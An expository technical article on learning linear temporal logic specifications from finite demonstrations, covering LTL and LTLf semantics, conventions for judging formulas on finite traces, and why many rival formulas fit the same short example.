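# Why finite demonstrations underdetermine linear temporal logic specifications, and how learners choose among the formulas that fit

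## Linear temporal logic and the task of learning a formula from examples

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Its formulas combine simple statements, such as "the door is closed", with operators that mean "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Engineers use these formulas to state what a program or robot has to do, and a computer can then check a design against them or build a controller that meets them. Because formulas are hard to write correctly, researchers have developed algorithms that infer them from recorded runs of a system. Many different formulas fit the same records, because the records are finite and the requirement covers behaviour that never ends. A learner therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the formulas.

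The interest in endless behaviour dates from the logic's introduction to computer science. Early work on program correctness dealt with programs that compute a result and stop. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this ignored operating systems and real-time programs, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation". He thought two notions, neither of which refers to a last step, covered most of what people want from such programs. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the run. For example, two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another later follows, as when an operating system grants every request it receives.

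### Propositions, letters and words

A robot works in a cold store and must keep a door closed. To reason about the robot, an engineer first chooses a finite set of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. Here p means "the door is closed" and q means "the robot is at its charging dock". A letter is the set of propositions true at one step, so two propositions give four possible letters: ∅, {p}, {q} and {p, q}. A trace is a finite sequence of letters. If the door is closed and the robot is away from its dock at each of three steps, the trace is {p}{p}{p}, or p p p for short. The choice of propositions matters because no formula over p and q can distinguish two runs that differ only in the robot's speed.

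An infinite word is a sequence of letters with no last position, and it represents a run that never ends. A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite word, but it can store a lasso, which is a finite beginning followed by a finite block that repeats forever. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) give their learner lassos as examples and store each one as a pair (u, v), where u is the beginning and v is the repeating block. The pair (p p p, ∅) describes a robot that keeps the door closed for three steps and then leaves it open forever.

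### The grammar and the operators

Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of the field, give the grammar in one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula is a proposition, the negation (¬) of a formula, two formulas joined by ∨ (or), a formula preceded by X (next), or two formulas joined by U (until). The other Boolean connectives, such as ∧ (and) and → (implies), follow from ¬ and ∨. "Eventually" is a special case of "until", F φ = true U φ, and "always φ" means that φ is never false, G φ = ¬F¬φ.

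The meaning of a formula depends on the word and on the step from which one reads it. Write w, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true of the word w from step i on", counting from step one. Then:

- w, i ⊨ p if p belongs to the letter at step i;
- w, i ⊨ ¬φ if w, i ⊨ φ does not hold;
- w, i ⊨ φ ∨ ψ if w, i ⊨ φ or w, i ⊨ ψ;
- w, i ⊨ X φ if w, i+1 ⊨ φ;
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step j ≥ i with w, j ⊨ ψ, and w, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

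A word satisfies φ if φ is true at the word's first step. For each temporal operator, the table gives one word that satisfies it and one that does not. The dots mean that the last letter repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning for the robot | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | the door is closed at the second step | ∅ p ∅ ∅ … | p ∅ ∅ ∅ … |
| F p | the door is closed at some step | ∅ ∅ ∅ p ∅ ∅ … | ∅ ∅ ∅ … |
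| G p | the door is closed at every step | p p p … | p p p ∅ p p … |
| p U q | the robot docks at some step, and the door is closed at every step before that | p p q ∅ ∅ … | p p p … |

People often misread U and X. The word p p p … fails p U q because the robot never docks, but many readers take "closed until it docks" to allow for that. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people's grasp of LTL. Half of a class of 57 students read U in this weaker way, as did nine of eleven students in a later round. X only moves the point of reading forward one step, so XXp constrains the third step alone. In a follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), some beginners took XXp to cover the steps in between as well. The formula that requires a closed door at each of the first three steps is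 p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp.

Most of the logic's expressive power comes from nesting its operators. GFp is true if, at every step, the door is closed then or at some later step, so it is closed infinitely often. FGp is true if the door stays closed from some step on. A robot that opens and closes the door on alternate steps forever satisfies GFp but violates FGp.

Nesting also makes formulas hard to get right. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a service robot that must deliver each object after picking it up, with no second pickup in between. The formula is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). Without the X, ¬pickup U deliver would have to hold at the step of the pickup itself. Since ¬pickup is false at that step, the formula would permit a pickup only at a step that also contains a delivery.

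### Languages, samples and consistent formulas

The language of a formula, L(φ), is the set of all words that satisfy it. Two formulas are equivalent if their languages are equal, even if they are written differently. For example, FXp and XFp are equivalent over infinite words because both mean that p holds at some step after the first. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) points out that equivalence depends on which words are allowed, and that these two formulas are not equivalent over sequences that continue past an infinite stretch. If L(φ) is a subset of L(ψ), every word that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so φ implies ψ.

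A learner receives a sample rather than a whole language. The sample is a pair S = (P, N) of finite sets of words, where P holds the positive examples and N the negative ones. A formula is consistent with the sample if every word in P satisfies it and no word in N does. Ten Cate and colleagues use a small sample with one positive example, p p, and two negative ones, ∅ p and p ∅. The formula p ∧ Xp is consistent with this sample. Fp is not, because it is true on ∅ p, a negative example. A demonstration is a positive example that records somebody or something doing the task correctly, so a learner that works from demonstrations alone has an empty N.

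The simplest version of the learning task, returning any formula consistent with a sample, is too easy. Neider and Gavran describe a method that always works if P and N have no word in common. For each positive word α and each negative word β, the learner finds the first step at which they differ and writes a formula, with enough Xs to reach that step, that is true of α and false of β. The learner then joins these formulas with "and" over all the negative words, and joins the results with "or" over all the positive ones. The final formula classifies every example correctly but is of little use, because it only lists the differences between the examples. Most papers therefore ask for a consistent formula of the smallest possible size.

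Size has two common definitions. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025), which studies the finite-trace variant of the logic, counts the nodes of the syntax tree, a diagram of how a formula breaks down into its parts. The counts differ when a part occurs more than once. An example from Neider and Roy, (p U Gq) ∨ X(Gq), has six distinct subformulas: the whole, p U Gq, X(Gq), Gq, p and q. Its tree has eight nodes, since Gq takes up two nodes each time it appears. For Gp, both counts give 2. For p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp, they give 5 and 8. The equivalent formula p ∧ X(p ∧ Xp) has only 7 nodes, so size depends on how a formula is written, not only on which traces satisfy it. In a smaller variation, Roy and Huang count nodes but treat a negated proposition such as ¬q as a single node.

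### Why learn formulas at all

The usual reason for learning LTL formulas from examples is that people write them badly, and there is decent evidence that they do. Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate short English sentences into LTL. A class of 57 students got 47% of their answers wrong, as did a later group of eleven. Among 29 researchers who had met LTL before, most of them in formal methods, 28% of answers were wrong. Error rates were lower, between 15% and 24%, when people translated formulas into English. In the follow-up study, people who already knew LTL got between 21% and 34% of their written formulas wrong, depending on the group, and novices got about two thirds wrong. The scenarios were simple, mostly panels of three coloured lights, and nobody had to use a tool that would have exposed a mistake. Industrial formulas are longer, but engineers can test them, so these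 error rates probably do not carry over directly.

The most common mistake in the 2022 study was a missing G, such as writing p instead of Gp for the robot in the cold store. The formula p constrains only the first step, so a synthesis tool (a program that builds a controller from a formula) could correctly return a controller that opens the door at the second step, and no part of the process would flag an error. One remedy is better teaching, and *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor for this purpose. Another is to learn the formula from examples, since a warehouse manager who could never write the pickup formula can still see that a run with two pickups and one delivery is wrong.

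A formula has several uses. In formal verification, a program checks that every run of a system lies in the language of the formula, and Neider and Roy describe the shortage of specifications as a major bottleneck there. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, name controller synthesis as another use, with autonomous vehicles and medical devices among the settings where a wrong specification could do serious harm. In planning, the formula is the goal that a sequence of actions has to reach. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, Bathie and colleagues point to work that uses formulas to guide what the system learns or to restrict what it may do. A more modest use is to understand a system, as when Neider and Gavran applied their learner to executions of a leader election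 protocol to find out what caused its inconsistencies.

Except perhaps in that last case, the whole language of the learned formula takes effect, including the runs that no example came near.

### Three closed steps

*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a single demonstration, p p p. The formulas Gp, Fp and p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp can each explain it. In the robot example, an observer sees the door stay closed for three steps and wants a formula for what the robot was doing.

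A robot that follows Gp must keep the door closed from step four onward. A robot that follows p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp may open the door at step four and leave it open, because it has met its requirement by the end of step three. A robot that follows Fp may also open the door at step four, since one closed step was enough, and on its next run it may leave the door open for all four steps as long as it closes it later.

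To say that all three formulas fit, a learner needs a convention for what "always" means on a finite demonstration. Fp and p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp are true on every infinite word that begins with p p p, so the demonstration establishes that they are true. But if p is the only proposition, Gp is true on exactly one of those words and false on the rest, so the demonstration alone doesn't determine whether Gp is true.

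## How a formula about endless behaviour is judged on a finite trace

Infinitely many infinite words begin with p p p, and a formula can be true on some of them and false on others. Gp is one such formula. Another is XXXp, which requires the door to be closed at step four.

Researchers have proposed several conventions for deciding whether a formula about endless behaviour fits a finite trace. These conventions give different results even for the short trace p p p, so the choice of convention partly determines which formulas compete to explain a trace.

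### What a finite trace can settle

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) classify finite traces by their infinite continuations in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, which studies how to check a program while it runs. A trace is a good prefix for a formula if every infinite word that begins with it satisfies the formula. It is a bad prefix if no such word does. For example, ∅ ∅ p is a good prefix for Fp, and p p ∅ is a bad prefix for Gp. The trace p p p is neither a good nor a bad prefix for Gp.

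A safety property is one whose every violation shows in a bad prefix. Gp is a safety property, because a word that violates it contains a first step with the door open, and nothing after that step can repair the damage. A liveness property is one that every finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proposed this definition to capture the intuition that "something good" eventually happens. In symbols, as Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, writes it, a set L of infinite words is a liveness property if

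∀u ∈ Σ* ∃w ∈ Σ^ω : uw ∈ L,

where Σ* is the set of all finite traces and Σ^ω the set of all infinite words. Fp, GFp and FGp are all liveness properties, since adding p p p … to any trace makes each of them true.

Some formulas, such as p U q, belong to neither class. The word p p p … violates p U q because the robot never docks, but the robot could still dock after any finite prefix of that word. The violation therefore has no bad prefix, so p U q isn't a safety property. It isn't a liveness property either, because a run that starts with the door open and the robot away from its dock has already failed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For p U q, the safety part is (p U q) ∨ Gp, which forbids opening the door before docking, and the liveness part is Fq. The only property in both classes is the trivial one that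 all words satisfy, because any word that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes.

No finite trace can refute a liveness property such as GFp, because however long the robot has left the door open, it may still start closing it again and again. No finite trace can confirm GFp either, because the door may stay open from the next step on. A single step with the door open refutes Gp, but no finite trace confirms it, because the door may be open at the next step. A single step with the door closed confirms Fp, but no finite trace refutes it, because the robot may close the door later.

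If each demonstration is the beginning of a longer correct run, it can rule out only the formulas for which it is a bad prefix. Liveness formulas have no bad prefixes, so no number of such demonstrations can rule one out.

### Treating the trace as the whole run

One way out is to assume that nothing comes after the last letter. LTLf, the finite-trace variant of the logic, keeps the grammar of LTL and changes what the temporal operators mean. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it as follows. For a trace w with n letters and a step i no later than n, the clauses for propositions and Boolean connectives stay as they were, and

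- w, i ⊨ X φ if i < n and w, i+1 ⊨ φ;
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step j with i ≤ j ≤ n and w, j ⊨ ψ, and w, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

F therefore means "at some step up to the last", and G means "at every step up to the last". Every formula is either true or false on every finite trace. On the trace p p p, Fp and Gp are both true, but XXXp is false because there is no fourth step.

Under the new clause for X, moving a negation past X can change a formula's meaning. Over infinite words, ¬XXXp and XXX¬p are equivalent, as both mean that the door is open at step four. On the finite trace p p p, ¬XXXp is true and XXX¬p is false, because the first holds whenever step four is missing and the second requires step four to exist. For this reason LTLf usually comes with a second operator, the weak next, written N in Camacho and McIlraith's *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear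 Temporal Logic* (2019). Nφ means that φ holds at the next step if there is one.

Confusing X with N can produce a formula that no finite trace satisfies. Over infinite words, GXp means that the door is closed at every step after the first. In LTLf it is false on every finite trace, because the last step has no successor and Xp fails there. GNp keeps the original meaning and is true on p p p. A learner that offers X but not N can still express it as G¬X¬p, but the two extra negations make the formula longer, so a learner that prefers small formulas is less likely to choose it.

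LTLf is a natural choice for tasks that end, such as a delivery, a plan with a goal, or a business process that closes a case. Camacho and McIlraith build their learner on it, using finite traces as both positive and negative examples. It fits less well when a trace ends only because someone stopped recording. Bauer and colleagues raise this objection for running programs, where another step will certainly come but its content is unknown. In the cold store, an observer who switches off the camera after three steps would have to conclude under LTLf that XXXp is false, although the robot may have kept the door closed all day.

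### Treating the trace as a beginning

Bauer and colleagues prefer a reading with three verdicts. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- true if uw ⊨ φ for every infinite word w;
- false if uw ⊨ φ for no infinite word w;
- undecided otherwise.

A good prefix gives the verdict "true" and a bad prefix gives "false". On the trace p p p, Fp is true, while Gp and XXXp are undecided.

The case for a third verdict rests on two maxims. Impartiality forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation could still overturn it. Anticipation requires a verdict as soon as all continuations agree. LTLf violates impartiality by making Gp true on p p p, even though p may fail at the next step. It violates anticipation by making the formula X true, which requires only that a next step exist, false on a one-letter trace, even though every infinite continuation has a second step. No reading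 with only two verdicts can be impartial, because it must make XXXp either true or false on p p p, although the answer depends on the unseen fourth letter.

Under an impartial semantics, the verdicts on a formula's parts don't always determine the verdict on the whole. For example, XXXp and XXX¬p are both undecided on p p p, but XXXp ∨ XXX¬p is true, because the door must be either closed or open at step four. Some useful formulas also never receive a verdict. Bauer and colleagues give the example G(r → Fa), which says that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Any finite trace can continue with a request that is never acknowledged, which violates the formula, or with an acknowledgement and no further requests, which satisfies it.

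They split "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", using the two-valued finite-trace reading to decide between them. If the trace ends with an open request, G(r → Fa) is presumably false, and if it ends with an acknowledgement, the formula is presumably true. Those verdicts seem sensible, but it is harder to defend calling XXXp presumably false on p p p. Nothing the robot has done suggests that the door will be open at step four, and the verdict comes entirely from the rule that X fails at the end of the trace.

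A learner usually needs a yes-or-no answer to whether a formula fits an example. *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples* (Göbl, 2023) uses two readings that give one. Under the existential reading, a formula holds on a trace if at least one infinite continuation satisfies it, meaning the trace isn't a bad prefix. Under the universal reading, it holds if every continuation satisfies it, meaning the trace is a good prefix. On the trace p p p, the formulas Fp, Gp, GFp, FGp and XXXp all hold under the existential reading, but only Fp of these five holds under the universal reading.

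Both readings cause problems for some formulas. As Göbl notes, every liveness formula holds on every trace under the existential reading, so positive examples never eliminate one. A single negative example, whatever it contains, eliminates them all, because a consistent formula must be false on every negative example. Under the universal reading, Gp and GFp hold on no trace. There can then be no positive example of "the door is always closed", so no learner could infer that formula from demonstrations.

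Bauer and colleagues also describe two older readings, the weak and strong views, which Eisner and co-workers introduced in 2003 for traces that have been cut short. By stipulation, every formula is true of the empty trace in the weak view, and none is in the strong view. X and U work as they do over infinite words, except that any step past the end leads to the empty trace. Negation switches between the views, so ¬φ is weakly true if φ is not strongly true. On the trace p p p, XXXp is weakly true and strongly false.

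For the formulas considered so far on p p p, the weak view agrees with the existential reading and the strong view with the universal one. Each view can differ from its matching reading when a formula contains two conditions on the same missing step. XXXp ∧ XXX¬p is weakly true on p p p, although no continuation has the door both closed and open at step four. XXXp ∨ XXX¬p is not strongly true, although every continuation satisfies it. The weak and strong views are simple to compute because they evaluate a formula part by part, but a learner that used the weak view would accept some contradictions as explanations of its data.

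### Completing the trace to a lasso

The learner can also invent an infinite continuation of the trace and apply the ordinary semantics of LTL. If it repeats the last letter forever, p p p becomes the infinite word p p p …, on which all the formulas in this section's table are true. If it instead adds endless steps at which nothing holds, the result is the lasso (p p p, ∅), on which Fp is true and the other five formulas are false.

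Which completion is better depends on what the propositions describe. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, consider repetition suitable when propositions describe the state of the world, and padding more natural when they stand for actions. A closed door stays closed if nobody touches it. But if the robot picks up an object in the last letter, repeating that letter gives a robot that picks up objects forever. The problem doesn't arise for a learner like Neider and Gavran's, which receives its examples as lassos.

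The table applies three of the conventions to p p p.

| Formula | LTLf | Three-valued verdict | Last letter repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fp | true | true | true |
| Gp | true | undecided | true |
| GFp | true | undecided | true |
| FGp | true | undecided | true |
| XXXp | false | undecided | true |
| GXp | false | undecided | true |

Only Fp has the same value in every column, and XXXp takes all three values. After seeing p p p, a learner that uses LTLf discards XXXp, while one that repeats the last letter keeps it as a candidate, although both have the same information about the robot.

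### Scores that discount later steps

Instead of a verdict, a learner can compute a number that measures how well a formula fits. Gupta and colleagues define two such scores for Janaka, their learning tool. One of them, the discounted score, lies between 0 and 1. It depends on a temporal discount α and a nesting discount β, each also between 0 and 1. Write V(φ, w) for the score of φ on a trace w with n letters, and w[i] for what remains of w after dropping its first i letters. Gupta and colleagues set

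- V(p, w) = 1 if the first letter of w contains p, and 0 otherwise;
- V(¬φ, w) = 1 − V(φ, w);
- V(φ ∨ ψ, w) = β · max{V(φ, w), V(ψ, w)};
- V(Xφ, w) = α · V(φ, w[1]);
- V(Fφ, w) = max over 0 ≤ i < n of αⁱ · V(φ, w[i]);
- V(Gφ, w) = 1 − max over 0 ≤ i < n of αⁱ · (1 − V(φ, w[i])).

With α = 0.9 and β = 1, Fp and Gp both score 1 on the trace p p p. The formula p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp scores only 0.81, because each X multiplies the score by 0.9 and a conjunction takes the lowest score among its parts. All three formulas are true on this trace in LTLf, so the discount breaks a tie, favouring Fp and Gp, which use a single operator to range over the whole trace.

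The discount also penalizes a late violation less than an early one. Gp scores 0 on ∅ p p, 0.1 on p ∅ p and 0.19 on p p ∅. This may be reasonable if the end of a recording is less reliable than its start, but for a cold store it's hard to see why an open door at step three should count for less than one at step one.

Gupta and colleagues introduce β to penalise complicated formulas, and they want p to score higher than p ∧ ¬q as an explanation of the one-letter trace p. Their discounted score doesn't achieve this, because φ ∧ ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) and β therefore applies to the negated parts. Both p and p ∧ ¬q score 1 whatever β is. With β = 0.9, the score of p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp on p p p even rises, to 0.83 or 0.85 depending on the bracketing. Their other score, which they call robust, does multiply a satisfied conjunction by β. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if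 not. For a formula such as Gp, it sums discounted contributions from every step, so a longer trace on which p always holds scores higher.

Neither score indicates how the run continues. With both discounts set to 1, the discounted score equals 1 exactly when the formula is true of the finite trace. XXXp scores 0 on the trace p p p, where it is also false under LTLf.

### How LTLf merges GFp and FGp

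GFp and FGp differ over infinite words, but they are equivalent in LTLf because both hold exactly when the last letter contains p, meaning that the door is closed at the last step. GFp requires a closed door at or after every step. Nothing follows the last step, so the door must be closed then, and that also satisfies the requirement for every earlier step. FGp requires the door to stay closed from some step to the end, and a closed door at the last step is both necessary and sufficient for that. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that putting "eventually" directly inside "always", or the reverse, gives nothing useful in LTLf. Nesting them with another connective in between still works, as in G(pickup → F deliver), which requires a delivery at or after the step of each pickup.

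The lasso that repeats p ∅ shows how much is lost when LTLf merges GFp and FGp. On the infinite run, GFp is true and FGp is false. If the recording stops after three steps, the trace is p ∅ p, and LTLf makes both formulas true. If it stops after four, the trace is p ∅ p ∅, and both are false. The verdict flips with each step, so it depends only on when the recording stopped.

GFp and FGp are equivalent in LTLf, so a learner that uses it can't separate them with any sample of finite traces, however the traces are labelled. Most of the other conventions also fail to separate them. The three-valued reading leaves both formulas undecided on every trace, the existential reading always accepts both, and the universal reading always rejects both. If the last letter is repeated forever, each formula is true exactly when that letter contains p, because a one-letter block can't alternate between p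 and not-p. To separate the formulas by verdict, the learner needs a lasso whose repeating block has at least two letters.

The discounted score distinguishes GFp from FGp on some finite traces. With α = 0.9, GFp scores 0.91 on p ∅ p and FGp scores 0.81. This happens to favour GFp, which is true on the alternating run, but the gap comes from the lower weight of step three, not from evidence of alternation.

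LTLf also distinguishes some formulas that are equivalent over infinite words, such as ¬Xp and X¬p. Moving from one logic to the other therefore changes which rival formulas are equivalent, not just how many there are.

### Formulas that keep their meaning

People routinely move formulas between LTL and LTLf, often without noticing, and frequently nothing goes wrong. To explain why, De Giacomo and colleagues introduce a new proposition, end, and extend a finite trace u with infinitely many steps at which end is true and every other proposition is false. They call an LTLf formula φ insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace u, φ is true of u in LTLf exactly when φ is true of the extended trace in LTL.

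Fp passes this test because p is false at every extra step, so those steps can't make Fp true if it was false on the trace. XXXp also passes. If the trace has no fourth step, XXXp is false in LTLf, and it is false on the extended word because p is false at step four. GXp passes because it is false on every trace in both settings. Gp fails because it is true of p p p in LTLf but false of the extended word, where the door is no longer closed after the trace ends. GFp and FGp fail for the same reason.

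De Giacomo and colleagues define a translation f that confines each operator to the steps before end. For instance, f(Gp) is G(p ∨ end), and f(Fp) is F(p ∧ ¬end). They prove that φ is insensitive exactly when φ and f(φ) agree on all extended words, which existing LTL tools can check. They also prove that combining insensitive formulas with ¬ and ∧ gives insensitive formulas.

They applied the check to DECLARE, a language for business processes that offers a fixed stock of formula patterns such as "b must follow every a". Of the 18 patterns, 17 are insensitive. The exception is meant to forbid task b directly after task a, but its published formula requires every step with a to have a next step without b. On a finite trace this also forbids a from being the last task, which none of the informal descriptions mention. Replacing X¬b with ¬Xb fixes the problem. Earlier authors had assumed that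 every formula survives the extension with end, and the result for DECLARE suggests why this caused them little trouble. Their standard patterns mostly specify what has to happen after some event, and there are no more events once the trace has ended.

A learner restricted to patterns of this kind can largely ignore the difference between the logics, but only if every proposition is false after the trace ends. For example, XXXp is insensitive, yet it is false on the finite trace p p p and becomes true if the last letter repeats forever. The restriction would also exclude Gp, which is probably the first formula anyone would want for the cold store.

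### Confusions between the two logics

People who use both LTL and LTLf confuse them, including researchers who work on them. In a study of misconceptions, Greenman and colleagues gave a questionnaire on their differences to two classes of students on a course about LTLf, and to attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics and some of their colleagues. One part asked whether equations such as ¬Xa = X¬a, which is valid in LTL, are also valid in LTLf. The students got 7% of these answers wrong in each year, and the symposium group got 21% wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, since the students had just had a lecture on LTLf, while many of the researchers answered within 15 minutes at a conference and fewer than half claimed to know LTLf in particular.

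The questions were about a panel of coloured lights, and many mistakes concerned the length of a trace. Seven answers were wrong about the formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), which says that each red light is followed by a step without red and then another red light. No finite trace with a red light satisfies this formula, because each red light requires another two steps later, but one respondent explained that the trace must have at least three states. Another question asked for an LTLf formula for a blue light that is on in the first state, off in the second, and alternates from then on. Nine answers used the weak next and so accepted a trace that stops after a single blue state. The same formula with X in place of the weak next is correct in LTL.

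Greenman and colleagues also asked for an LTL formula stating that the green light is on in the final state. No such formula exists, because an infinite word has no final state. Six answers, all from students, were FG(green). That formula is correct in LTLf, where it means that the last letter contains green. A synthesis tool that treats it as LTL would build a panel whose green light eventually comes on and stays on forever.

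## The rival formulas that fit one short demonstration

Under LTLf, every formula is either true or false on p p p, so one can check rivals one by one. There are infinitely many formulas, but a small class of 13 is enough to show how the rivals relate. The class consists of p alone and p preceded by one or two of the operators X, F and G, with repeats allowed (1 + 3 + 9 = 13).

Twelve of the thirteen formulas fit the demonstration p p p. The exception is GXp, which no finite trace satisfies. The twelve include four equivalent pairs (FFp and Fp, GGp and Gp, FXp and XFp, GFp and FGp), so they define only eight different languages.

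| Formulas | True if | On p p ∅ | On ∅ p p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fp, FFp | p holds at some step | true | true |
| p | p holds at the first step | true | false |
| XFp, FXp | p holds at some step after the first | true | true |
| Xp | there is a second step and p holds there | true | true |
| XXp | there is a third step and p holds there | false | true |
| FGp, GFp | p holds at the last step | false | true |
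| XGp | there is a second step and p holds from there to the end | false | true |
| Gp, GGp | p holds at every step | false | false |

The count of eight depends on the choice of logic. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, use rewriting rules such as FFp = Fp and FXp = XFp to avoid testing the same requirement twice. They work with infinite words, where GFp and FGp differ and GXp means the same as XGp, so the thirteen formulas have nine languages instead of eight. The count of eight also assumes that every trace has at least one letter. Roy and Huang allow the empty trace, on which every formula that starts with G is true and every formula that starts with F is false. GFp and FGp differ on that trace, and Gp no longer implies Fp. The rest of this example excludes the empty trace.

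### The order of strictness

In the diagram, a line leads from each formula up to the next weaker ones that it implies.

```
               Fp
          ____/ | \____
         /      |      \
      XFp      FGp      p
      / \      / \     /
   XXp   Xp   /   \   /
           \ /     \ /
           XGp      Gp
```

Fp is the weakest of the eight formulas, since the other seven all imply it. None of the eight implies all the others. Gp does not imply Xp, XXp or XGp, because it is true on the one-letter trace p, where those three are false because they require a second or third step. If every run lasts at least three steps, Gp implies the other seven and is the strictest.

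Suppose someone labels p p ∅ as negative, because the robot opened the door at the third step. This removes p, Xp, XFp and Fp, which are all true on p p ∅, and leaves Gp, XXp, XGp and FGp. A second negative example, ∅ p p, leaves only Gp, because the other three don't restrict the first step.

The three labelled traces therefore leave only one language within this class, but formulas outside it also fit. The longer formula p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp fits all three traces, and so does p ∧ XXp, which ignores the second step. Labelling p ∅ p as negative would rule out p ∧ XXp. No trace of three letters can separate Gp from p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp, since both require p at each of the three steps. Traces of other lengths can, since p p p ∅ satisfies only the longer formula and p p satisfies only Gp.

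### What each kind of label removes

A positive example removes every formula that is false on it. Such a formula is too strict because its language excludes a correct run. Any stricter formula excludes the same run, so it is removed too. Suppose p ∅ p had been a second correct demonstration, in which the robot briefly opened the door to let a pallet through. It would remove Gp and Xp. It would also remove XGp, which is stricter than Xp and lies below it in the diagram.

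A negative example rules out every formula that is true on it. Such a formula is too weak because it permits a wrong run, and any weaker formula permits that run too. When p p ∅ rules out Xp, it must therefore also rule out XFp and Fp, which are weaker than Xp. A positive example can rule out Fp only by ruling out the whole class, since all the other formulas imply Fp. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot rule out formulas that are too weak.

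Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, give a larger example. A robot collects waste from an office (o) and empties it into a container (c), passing through a hallway (h). Their positive trace is h h h h o h c h, and their negative one, h h h h c h o h h, visits the two places in the wrong order. The formula F(o ∧ FXc), which requires the office first and the container later, fits both. They then add two negative traces in which the robot visits the places in the right order but enters a wet area (w):

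- h h h h h o w c h h h
- h h h h h w o w c w w

F(o ∧ FXc) is true on both, so it is too weak. Adding G¬w gives F(o ∧ FXc) ∧ G¬w, which fits all four traces.

The four traces don't single out that formula, although it sounds like what the robot's owner would want. XXXXo also fits them. It requires the robot to be in the office at step five, which happens in the positive trace and in none of the negative ones. XXXXo is much shorter, but nobody would accept it as a description of the task.

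### How rivals arise

Weakening a formula is the easiest way to produce a rival. If a formula is true on every positive example, so is anything it implies. Gp fits p p p, so Gp ∨ q and G(p ∨ q) do too. If there are no negative examples, the weakening can continue all the way to the formula true, which Neider and Roy observe is the smallest formula that fits any set of positive examples. Negative examples limit the weakening, because a formula must be false on them to fit. But Gp ∨ q is still false on both negative examples above. It differs from Gp only on traces where the robot starts at its dock, and the robot never docks in these examples.

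At the opposite extreme, a formula can describe the recording letter by letter. With p as the only proposition, the formula

p ∧ X(p ∧ X(p ∧ ¬X true))

is true on p p p and on no other trace, because ¬X true says that there is no further step. With several positive examples, a learner can join one such description for each of them with "or". *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020), which learns LTL formulas that describe recurrent neural networks (networks that process sequences), relies on the fact that LTL can characterise any finite set of words exactly. That is of little comfort to the owner of the cold store, since the formula above rejects a robot that keeps the door closed for four steps instead of three.

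Other rivals agree on every trace up to the length of the recordings and differ only on longer ones. XXXp is false on every trace with three letters or fewer, so for any formula φ that fits the sample, φ ∨ XXXp and φ ∧ ¬XXXp give the same verdicts as φ on those traces. For example, Gp ∨ XXXp fits all three labelled examples but also accepts ∅ ∅ ∅ p, where the door stays open for three steps and then closes. Replacing XXX with a longer string of Xs gives a different rival each time, so no finite sample can rule out all of them.

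Rivals can also differ only in situations missing from the demonstration. The demonstration {p}{p}{p} doesn't include a visit to the dock, so G(q → p), "the door is closed whenever the robot is docked", and G(q → ¬p), "the door is open whenever the robot is docked", are both true on it. Schuppan (2012), in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*, describes the same effect in verification as antecedent failure, where a formula G(ψ → ψ′) holds of a system only because ψ never becomes true in any of its runs. The effect seems to be common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a report by Beer and co-workers that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in this way when engineers first verify a new hardware design. Those engineers checked handwritten formulas against a whole design. A few recorded runs cover far fewer situations, so a learner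 that relies on them probably faces the problem more often.

Sometimes a situation is missing because it can't occur. Roy and Huang handle this case by defining equivalence relative to an environment. If L(E) is the set of traces that an environment E can produce, then φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E if no trace in L(E) satisfies one of them and violates the other:

L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

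where △ collects the traces that belong to exactly one of the two languages. One of their environments is a simulated taxi. "The passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is eventually in the taxi and later delivered" are different formulas, but they agree on every trace the simulator can produce, because a delivery requires a pickup.

Such coincidences were frequent in their experiments. When any sequence of letters was allowed, their learner found an average of 12 to 20 rivals per run that were equivalent to its current hypothesis. When the traces had to come from a simulated environment, it found about 300, although it searched far fewer formulas.

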